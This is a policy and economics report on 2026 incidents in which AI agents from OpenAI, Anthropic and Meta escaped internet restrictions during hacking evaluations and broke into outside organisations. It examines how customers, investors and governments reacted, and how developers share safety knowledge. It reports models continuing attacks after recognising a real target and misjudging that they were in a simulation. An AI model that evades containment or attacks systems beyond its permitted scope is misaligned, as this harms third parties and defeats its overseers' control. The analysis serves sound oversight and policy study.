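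Ramp's records could also help test whether coding or safety explains Anthropic's growth. The growth should be concentrated in companies with many programmers if coding explains it, while hospitals and insurers should favour Anthropic unusually often if safety does. Ramp finds that information, finance and professional services lead in buying AI, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because banks employ many programmers and also worry a lot about regulators. The test would have to compare companies in the same industry that employ different numbers of programmers.

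Anthropic's change to its retention rule in November 2026 makes a third test possible because it altered one kind of safety without changing the models. Researchers could compare companies that handle confidential files with companies that don't, before and after the change. Suppose the share using Fable rises from 10% to 18% among law firms and from 20% to 23% among shops. The new rule would probably account for about five of the law firms' eight extra points. That would measure how much buyers value data protection, which they already seem to want. Measuring how much they value precautions against catastrophe would take a change that they could see and that didn't affect their own data, prices or models. The weakened pause promise of February came closest to that.

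## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 did to the other developers

The AI agent break-ins of summer 2026 came closer to testing the two incentives than any survey has. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. If safety wins customers, some of OpenAI's should have moved to Anthropic, and if one accident harms every developer, Anthropic should have lost sales too. But on 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, so it looked like the more careful company for only nine days.

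### The disclosures

Hugging Face first disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked its systems, but it didn't know whose. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, during an internal test of their hacking ability, the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

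Anthropic then reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests, with the earliest incident in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environment, left them connected.

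Meta followed in the first week of August, blaming a mistake by its testing partner for letting one of Meta's models reach the internet and hack an outside organisation (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*).

On 26 August OpenAI published a longer technical report. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI, published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline begins in May, so the outside review left out most of the period in which OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

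### How one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted its search, and the dates fit. On 23 July, two days after the announcement, Anthropic began checking 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, so the incidents might never have been discovered without OpenAI's accident.

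The worked model left out this kind of harm. It includes customers who change their minds and governments that write new rules, but here a developer checked itself for its rival's fault and found something similar. Anthropic chose to check and urged other developers to do the same. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have had little reason to reveal break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, unless it feared that the news would come out later. That fear would be stronger at Anthropic than elsewhere, because a developer that sells itself on safety has more to lose from a cover-up.

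It is less clear what led to Meta's disclosure. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation. Meta could have learned about its problem through that investigation, or by checking its own records after reading the news.

Irregular worked for several developers at once. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that it was behind the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems. Irregular's spokesperson called the three incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Like Halliburton, the contractor at both blown-out oil wells, Irregular was a shared contractor, so customers couldn't have avoided the problem by switching from one of its clients to another.

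The shared contractor doesn't account for every break-in. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack happened during its own internal tests, so the OpenAI incident at Irregular seems to have been separate. A contractor's mistake also doesn't excuse its clients. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked the environment's internet access before the tests and monitored them as they ran.

Irregular wouldn't tell Martin whether other clients had the same problem. A buyer comparing developers' records that August would therefore have been wrong to trust those with nothing to report, since some of them may not have looked. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's note to companies that use such agents, says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer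 hypothetical.

### What the developers said about one another

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It added that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and then listed how its own incidents differed. It had discovered them through its own review. Claude had used a connection that was open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Its newest model had also stopped when it identified its target as real.

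Each account suits the company that gave it, though both may still be true. A developer that has had an accident benefits if people conclude the accident could have happened to anyone, while its rival benefits if they think something was wrong at that developer in particular.

Anthropic's list is the more flattering of the two, but its own report qualifies it. Anthropic reviewed its records only after OpenAI's news. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison, and it was talking to METR about an outside review. This reads more like damage limitation than a sales pitch, although what Anthropic's sales staff told customers in private is unknown.

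By September Anthropic was defending itself against Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and who had resigned and said that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Anthropic claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hearing that from Anthropic's own staff would have made it harder for a buyer to see OpenAI as the only dangerous developer.

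### Whether customers left

Ramp's payment records show no sign that companies left OpenAI in large numbers. The table continues the series from the spring. The September figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, and the October figures come from Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The June figures are calculated from the July changes in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

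| Month (2026) | Companies paying Anthropic | Companies paying OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Meta's disclosure, OpenAI's full report |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | OpenAI begins selling GPT-6 Astra |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

In the worked model, the faulty developer loses 10% of its business after a minor accident. If one in ten of OpenAI's customers had left without being replaced, its share in the table would have fallen by about four points, but it rose slightly. New customers could have hidden some departures, but hardly that many.

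Anthropic's gain of 1.1 points in July is weak evidence of a competition effect, because OpenAI's role became public with only 11 days of the month left and many of the new customers must have decided before then. In August, the first full month after the news, Anthropic gained just 0.3 points. Differences that small mean little, because Ramp revises its data. It first published an August share of 39.8% for OpenAI, but reported in its September letter that the share had risen by 1.12 points to 40.6%, which implies 39.5% for August.

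xAI, which Ramp now calls SpaceXAI, gained most clearly, despite having one of the worst reputations for safety. Its share of companies rose from about 3.1% in June to 6.3% in October, although it had failed the AI Safety Index that summer. Kharazian attributes its growth to a strong coding product, a popular agent and plenty of computing capacity.

The data also give little sign that customers turned against the whole industry. The share of companies paying for any AI rose by 0.40 percentage points in August, 0.62 in September and 1 in October, when it reached 56.8%. Spending on tokens, the chunks of text by which developers bill their customers, barely grew in August and September because prices fell while customers bought more tokens.

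The same thing happened in October, when token spending rose by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI while the average price fell by 21%. This implies that customers used over a quarter more tokens than the month before. Kharazian also finds that customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending he could classify by department, up from 0.8% in June. He thinks they may be using models for chatbots. If so, companies were having AI talk to their own customers in the months after the break-ins, which they would have been slow to do if the break-ins had frightened them.

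### Revenue in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, a sharp slowdown from the previous quarter's 144% growth. OpenAI had the most notorious accident but grew about as fast as Anthropic, its safety-branded rival. Its revenue rose by roughly 50% to $10 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

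The growth rates also imply that Anthropic took about 63% of the two companies' combined revenue in both the second and third quarters. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, which makes their revenue levels harder to compare. Comparing each company's growth with its own past mostly avoids that problem.

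Press reports disagree about OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest pace of sales projected over a year). Axios reported in late September that it was nearly $70 billion. The Paypers (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI told investors it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, treats the lower figure as a revision due partly to different accounting.

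The quarterly total makes the lower figure more believable. If sales grew steadily by about 14.5% a month, or 50% over a quarter, September's would have been about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion annualised. Faster growth at the end of the quarter could lift that to $50 billion. Reaching $70 billion would take $5.8 billion in September, more than half of OpenAI's sales for the whole quarter.

Business customers had the most reason to care about a hacking accident, but their share of OpenAI's revenue passed half that quarter, according to Blake. OpenAI had expected to reach that threshold only by the end of the year. Consumer subscriptions also held up. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, slightly more than in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

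### What else changed at the same time

These figures can't show that the accident had no effect, because OpenAI might have grown faster without it. At least three other things helped it. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in early September and told investors that growth had accelerated after the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products was picking up. OpenAI also cut prices to win customers from Anthropic, according to Jin. Anthropic cut prices too, but in July Fable 5 still cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time.

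Anthropic also had problems, including the guardrails on Fable 5 and the unpopular Opus models that Mowshowitz partly blames for its slower growth. Its own break-ins then removed much of the contrast with OpenAI that a competition effect depends on. A purchasing manager who wanted to punish OpenAI in August could reasonably have doubted that switching would make a difference.

OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved in a break-in, but businesses still spent more on it in July than on Fable 5, the flagship of the developer best known for caution. Sol accounted for 23% of business spending on OpenAI's models that month, and Fable 5 brought in about three-quarters as much as Sol. Ramp attributes Fable's weak start, which began before the accident, to its price.

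Customers most likely stayed calm because they lost nothing. OpenAI said the episode hadn't affected its customers' data or the functionality or availability of its products. The people harmed were at Hugging Face. A bank that uses ChatGPT to summarise reports would have noticed nothing on the day of the attack. The accident was a failure to keep a powerful model under control. Preventing such failures is part of guarding against catastrophe, the kind of safety that buyers have the least reason to pay for. Customers' calm is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a leak of their own files, which would hurt the people who decide whether to renew.

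The accident did slow OpenAI down, because it delayed its largest training runs while it improved its security. By early October it had cancelled a planned release of a newer Astra model over security concerns, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Delays like these help rivals even if no customer leaves, because most of the money comes from new models. But OpenAI imposed these delays itself, and they didn't stop Astra from selling well.

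### Whether investors blamed the industry

An event study of these disclosures would have the same problem as the toy research. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in July. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX did, but an 11-day window around OpenAI's announcement would overlap with one around Anthropic's. Even a clear fall in Alphabet's share price would be hard to interpret, because Alphabet competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it.

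Private valuations, a rough measure of the effect, went up. OpenAI's was $852 billion in March, according to a Reuters report from September, and by November it was completing a funding round at $1.25 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. In early October, after the summer's disclosures, prospective buyers of its shares considered up to $2 trillion fair.

That estimate then fell, but the timing points to other causes. According to The Paypers, buyers lowered it to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances in October. It dropped again after 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on that exchange, fell 6.4% in a day. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributes investors' doubts in those weeks to the industry's enormous spending and mounting debts. This was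 a kind of contagion, but it came from the industry's finances rather than an accident. Rike and Buchanan report that Nvidia's chief executive also resigned shortly before the listing, which would make AI share prices that month harder to interpret.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had set eight days earlier. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at about $97.17, up 17.1% from the offer price. Investors bought the shares even though they had read the prospectus's warning about a rival's accident. However, an analyst quoted by Khaleej Times suggested that some of them may not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

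Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can get a cleaner test from the next accident at OpenAI by running an event study on Anthropic's shares. Most earlier shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, so researchers will have to account for any fall in the price when those limits expire.

### Whether governments blamed the industry

Politicians were quicker than customers to treat the break-ins as the whole industry's problem, though many were already moving that way. When Anthropic made its disclosure, the White House was debating stricter regulation of AI companies and had until that weekend to draft a voluntary framework, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

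The clearest candidate for contagion is an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September. But according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. So the break-ins didn't start it, though they may have given the investigators more to ask about.

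The British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to City AM, he noted that some people feared the end of humanity while others suspected "marketing hype" before AI companies went public, but he wanted governments to step in "either way". If governments act however they interpret a warning, a careful developer can't avoid intervention by being right. City AM ties his call to Coxon's resignation as well as to the break-ins, so the break-ins were at most part of the cause.

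The American midterm elections in November show that a political backlash may have little to do with safety. Khaleej Times writes that AI arguably helped the Democrats win heavily, but the voters it describes were sceptical of data centres. Investors then marked down one developer, SpaceX, because of its owner Elon Musk's ties to President Trump, according to Kharazian, who thinks they overreacted.

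### Pacing together or competing

In September the developers' leaders began to talk about slowing down together. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that countries cooperate. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

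The theory from the earlier sections predicts which of Amodei's steps a developer would take alone. Shared fate gives every company a reason to want a slower industry, but none wants to slow down while the others free-ride. An embedded evaluator is a smaller burden, and a developer can point to it as a precaution. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but will pace its development only together with the rest of the industry. Accepting evaluators therefore looks like competition on visible safety, while the condition on pacing looks like a collective action problem.

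Rivalry could also explain the essay's timing. Amodei called for a slower pace nine days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra, when Anthropic's models were losing ground. A slowdown would have given Anthropic time to catch up. But Anthropic had by then found that its own models had broken into three organisations, and its spokesperson argued that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace releases. Rivalry and concern about safety would both lead to the same essay, and Amodei may have had both motives.

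Altman's agreement is harder to explain by rivalry, because OpenAI had the stronger new model and would have given up more by slowing down. His pledge on evaluators did come about two months after his company's accident, when it badly needed to restore trust. But it came before the White House accord at the end of the month, so the accord can't have forced it. His agreement is the best evidence from 2026 for a race to the top, though agreeing to evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

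Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with them. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model called Muse over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In effect, he was saying that each company can look after its own safety. One of Meta's models had hacked an outsider a month earlier. Meta's place in the market could also explain his position. In the worked model, a small challenger has less reason than the market leaders to want common standards, and Meta sells far less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI. However, xAI is in a similar position and Musk endorsed the essay, though his post didn't commit xAI to anything.

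On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its main terms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

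Shared fate explains why competitors signed the same accord in the same room. Zuckerberg signed it too, which suggests that he objected to slowing down, not to joint commitments. But companies that mainly wanted to avoid a stricter law would also sign it. The accord is weaker than the nuclear industry's arrangement, in which rivals inspect one another's plants and an insurer charges more for bad ones. Under the accord, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Chemical companies tried something similar after Bhopal with a program called Responsible Care, which calmed the public before there was good evidence that it had cut pollution.

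The White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire those auditors. Until the auditors report, outsiders have only the companies' own statements as evidence that anything has changed since July. Ramp's figures suggest that few customers were waiting for the auditors' findings.

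## Which safety knowledge developers share and which they keep

Whether developers share their safety methods may show which they take more seriously, the chance to outsell rivals on safety or the risk of being harmed by rivals' accidents. A developer that expects to gain when rivals fail has reason to keep its methods to itself, while one that fears their accidents has reason to share them. Published research is an imperfect test because it also advertises the developer's care to customers and job applicants. Private sharing is better evidence because customers don't see it.

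### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that AI companies launched in July 2023. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 every member signed an agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

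- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking, or the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum says it is meant for risks to national security and public safety, which do not include problems like chatbots inventing refund policies. This scope roughly matches the worked model's prediction, since developers lose from their rivals' severe accidents but gain from their minor ones.

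It is much harder to tell how members have used the agreement. About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber misuse. The update gave no numbers and no example of a company that fixed a fault because a competitor had warned it. The full agreement isn't public, according to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, so outsiders can't tell whether it has any means of enforcement.

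None of the three categories plainly covers a developer's own mistakes, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before it publicly announced a break-in, and Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins only after that announcement. If the members had shared their near-misses, Anthropic might have searched sooner.

xAI isn't a member either. If an industry's reputation depends on its worst company, as the study of chlorine makers suggests, the members should want xAI in the agreement more than anyone. The Forum has said it intends to try sharing with other frontier developers, but hasn't named them.

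### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the usual filters so that the tests would measure the models themselves, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved as well as Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed a developer's rules well when users tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3. On questions that often lead models to invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

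OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other publish safety findings about its models that a salesperson could use against it. That is hard to explain if both mainly hoped to profit from the other's failures. But both risked little, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks before publication and the worst findings concerned older models. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. The companies called the joint testing a pilot, and no later round has had comparable publicity.

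### Project Glasswing and open tools

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. It instead gave trusted partners limited access through Project Glasswing, and they used the model to strengthen their defences. Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI, were among the launch partners, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Since developers rely on much of the same software, a security hole that a partner fixes can no longer be used against OpenAI either.

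But the partners received access to a product, not to the methods Anthropic uses to control it. Glasswing also showed Anthropic's strongest model to large companies that might later buy it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that a broader release would have made it easier for competitors to copy Mythos through distillation. The restriction therefore protected Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

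Developers also give away safety tools. Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests models for bad behaviour through simulated conversations, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a safety policy. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which helps researchers examine the inner workings of its Gemma models. A rival that uses Petri to find a fault in its own model takes no customers from Anthropic, but the full method for training Claude would help that rival build a better competing model.

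Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, hasn't always shared the most. A late-2025 table from the Future of Life Institute lists eight OpenAI reports since February 2024 on how people had misused its models, compared with two from Anthropic and one from Google. The institute found none from Meta about frontier models. The number of reports is a poor guide to their quality, but it shows that OpenAI was regularly telling its rivals about attacks.

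### What stays private

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some safety knowledge secret, since publishing it would help attackers. A criminal with an exact copy of the filters that protect Claude could test thousands of prompts on it, unobserved, until one got through. This reason is much stronger for some secrets than for others.

| Knowledge | Who usually receives it | Would publishing it help attackers? |
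|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Everyone, through system cards | A little |
| Jailbreaks that still work | Forum members, in some cases | Yes |
| Exact design of safeguards | Few outsiders | Yes |
| Full list of training data | Few outsiders | Mostly no |
| Near-misses | Few outsiders, unless a law requires a report | Rarely, with the technical details removed |

When a developer says it keeps information secret for safety, one test is whether it shares that information with people who aren't attackers. Jailbreaks pass this test because members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange them privately. Full lists of training data mostly fail it. A list of the virus papers a developer removed might help an attacker, but a list of novels and news sites would mainly help competitors and authors who want to sue over copyright.

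Developers share least about near-misses. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI told it about internal plans for responding to them. Attackers would learn almost nothing from the number of times a model had reached the internet during a test, so developers more likely keep such numbers private because customers, regulators and lawyers would learn a good deal from them.

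Amodei has since proposed roughly the division that the security argument supports. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, his principles for AI legislation would require developers to disclose serious incidents publicly and to show sensitive material to independent evaluators or regulators. These rules would apply to every developer, so they don't show how much Anthropic would disclose if its rivals disclosed nothing.

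### Two precedents for sharing

In 1959, Volvo began fitting its cars with the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. It patented the design but let other car makers use it for free. Volvo kept its reputation for safety, and it has advertised both the belt and its decision to share it ever since. An AI developer can therefore sell itself on safety and still share a safety method with its competitors.

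Free access to the seat belt patent wasn't enough to put the belt in every car. American rules required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, and many drivers didn't wear them until laws required it. Publishing a good way to contain AI agents may also achieve little if rivals find it slow or expensive to adopt. Publishing a seat belt's design doesn't make the belt less effective, but some AI safeguards work less well once attackers know how they work.

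American airlines share information about their own mistakes, which is similar to what AI developers withhold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, began a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing in 2007. Airlines contribute data from aircraft recorders and voluntary reports by pilots and other staff. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data and removes details that would identify the source. An airline can compare its rate of risky landings with the industry's, but not with a named competitor's. The terms limit the data to safety work, so an airline can't use it to compete and the FAA can't use it to punish anyone.

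The ban on competitive use would take a selling point away from Anthropic, as would copying INPO's private grades. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. A risky landing could have happened at any of dozens of airlines, but readers would almost immediately identify the source of a report about 1,200 agents messaging one another.

### The antitrust limit

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and Just Security warns that public safety arguments tend to fare badly even then.

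A developer that warns a rival about a new jailbreak is unlikely to face antitrust trouble, but one that agrees with a rival to delay new models by three months might, because a court could treat the delay as a limit on output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, says existing legal protections only partly cover such agreements. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and either agency can take months to review a particular plan.

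Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. They based the complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver. Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

Distillation is the clearest example of the law's effect. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". *Frontier Model Forum*, a consultant's blog post relaying a Bloomberg report, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing detection methods through the Forum in April 2026. Both accounts can be true if the companies shared ways to detect distillation but made no joint plan to stop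 it.

Fear of antitrust law may also be an excuse for not sharing. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries limit cooperation too. In September the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A developer that blames the law but never asks for a meeting probably has another reason for not sharing.

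### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove some of this uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

1. Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks.
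2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the restriction.

The six risks covered are theft or distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of infrastructure, AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off, AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers, and weak protection against unauthorised access. Everyday errors aren't covered, so an agreement between developers to spend less on preventing minor accidents would stay illegal. In the worked model, two developers could profit from such an agreement.

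A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that its "exclusive purpose" was to reduce the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

The protections against abuse are weaker for delays than they first appear. The bill's statement that the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts applies only to information sharing. Companies agreeing to a delay would still have to prove their exclusive purpose, which should rule out an ordinary price-fixing deal. However, they would only have to notify the Justice Department, not wait for its approval, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might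 never learn why a new model was late.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*, with no sign of a vote since. A matching House bill had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the must-pass annual defence bill, before further negotiations. It is uncertain whether any exemption will survive. In mid-November, experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether developers needed one at all.

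### When cooperation becomes collusion

Critics worry that developers would use an antitrust exemption to protect their profits. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. Some lawmakers share the suspicion, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports.

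The fear is reasonable because racing endangers customers but also benefits them, as the falling price of tokens shows. If the leading developers agreed to hold back new models for three months, they would have more time for testing but less reason to cut prices on the models they already sold. The agreement could both reduce the risk of a catastrophe and raise the developers' profits, and a court would struggle to decide which purpose was "exclusive".

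The case for letting competitors share warnings is much stronger than the case for letting them agree on delays. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Just Security replies that official reassurance wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The writers advised the bill's sponsors, but they have a useful precedent. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said sharing information about cyberattacks was generally lawful, but companies stayed worried until Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year.

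That exemption covered information and help, but not agreements to slow down. Congress could do the same for AI by passing the bill's first exemption without the second. This would leave the hardest collective action problem unsolved, since each developer would still have to delay alone. A government that wanted every developer to wait could order a delay itself, so that companies would not have to negotiate one in private.

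### Audits and ratings

A better arrangement would reward a developer for its own safety without giving it a reason to welcome accidents at other companies. An independent audit can do this if every developer that meets the standard passes. A ranking is less suitable because a developer can rise when a competitor gets worse, which gives it a reason not to help competitors. Newspapers tend to report even the AI Safety Index, which grades companies against an absolute standard, as a contest.

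Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers' compliance from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a draft House bill under which government-licensed auditors would look for serious safety incidents. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would face a penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty would matter mainly if customers or insurers also reacted to the violation.

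An auditor that a developer chooses and pays may hesitate to fail it, which is already a weakness of the White House accord. Hot Air claims that many of the organisations likely to conduct audits have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Those ties aren't proof of the scheme the article alleges, but a regulator should still check them before granting a licence. Even an honest auditor can only apply the tests it has, and a developer may prepare for those and neglect everything else.

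### Confidential incident reporting

Incident reports could spread the lessons of an accident without turning the accident into a marketing opportunity. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks its signatories to report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In July Senator Mark Warner proposed a voluntary reporting system for the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

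Reports to a regulator don't automatically reach rivals. If Anthropic had discovered its April break-in at the time and reported it only to a regulator, OpenAI might still have run its July tests without checking for the same fault. A useful system would also have to send the technical lesson to other developers quickly, perhaps through a neutral body like MITRE.

Confidential reports, like INPO's private grades, encourage honesty but hide companies' records from buyers. A sensible compromise is to keep near-misses confidential and publish serious accidents, so that a developer doesn't lose customers for catching a problem early. But a strict threshold for "serious" would keep most warnings private, and no system can collect reports of incidents that a developer hasn't noticed.

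### Insurance

Insurance can reward care directly, because a careful developer can pay a lower premium whether or not its rivals have accidents. But a company that knows someone else will pay for its losses may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. In a December 2025 paper, Trout examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, make it bear part of each loss or refuse to cover it. They can also fund safety research.

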